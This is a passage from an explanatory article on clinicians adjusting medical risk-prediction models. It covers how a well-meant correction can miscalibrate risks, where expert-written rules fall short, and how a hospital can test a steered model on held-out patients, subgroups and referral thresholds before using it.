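Steering can also build a physician's mistake into the model. For the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, an accurate model predicted a risk of 28% for patients who took a helpful drug and 7.4% for those who didn't. A physician who correctly believes that the drug works could reasonably think the model has reversed its effect. If she lowers the drug's score until the predicted risk for treated patients is 6%, the model will underestimate the risk for all 240 of them, 67 of whom will have a bad outcome.

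Medical knowledge can also be correct but too imprecise for prediction. Trojan and colleagues asked an expert to write warning signs for patients having cancer treatment, such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and a cough. When the researchers set thresholds for these signs and applied them to 214 patients' symptom diaries, the signs caught none of the 54 unplanned consultations and hospital stays. Rules that a program learned from the diaries did better, but they flagged only 19% of the entries that should have raised an alert, and only 5% of their alerts were right. Two oncologists then suggested improvements to the learned rules, but the researchers say only that these might help.

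Experts also disagree about which factors matter. One health worker in the *EXMOS* research said that some specialists would consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, while nurses wouldn't. If both could adjust a shared model, each might undo the other's changes. In the interviews, most participants who had seen only explanations of the model worried that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. Some participants wanted a group of colleagues to approve changes, or a way to return to an earlier version.

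### Testing a steered model before use

A hospital should treat a steered model as a new one and compare it with the old version on patients whose records weren't used in the steering. For Mr Hale's model this needn't take a year, because the hospital can use old records with known outcomes. The comparison should also include records from another hospital, where a clinician's correction may help more or do unexpected harm.

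Two models can have the same AUC and still make different predictions for individual patients, as the two prostate cancer models did, so the hospital should check more than overall accuracy. It should look separately at patients who take furosemide with amlodipine and those who take furosemide without it, and compare each group's predicted risks with how many were admitted. If the hospital refers everyone above 20%, it should also list the patients whose predicted risk crosses that threshold because of the change. Someone whose risk falls from 22% to 17% would lose a referral because of a correction made for Mr Hale.

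The hospital also needs a fair comparison to judge what the clinician's input adds. Shi and colleagues made one by retraining on the same images with and without the outlines. When clinicians change the training data, researchers could compare their changes with the same number of random ones, testing both on patients whose results nobody has seen.

Review by colleagues would catch some errors, but it can't replace these tests. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians charts of the main reasons for their two models' predictions, and asked which was better for each of 216 patients. The difference was clearer to the clinicians when the models differed more in how they reached a prediction. Reviewers may therefore miss a small change that affects many patients. RetainVis can retrain its model in under a second, but a physician in a clinic has no time to check the effect on other patients.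 It would be safer for her to propose the change and leave the model as it is until someone has tested the change.
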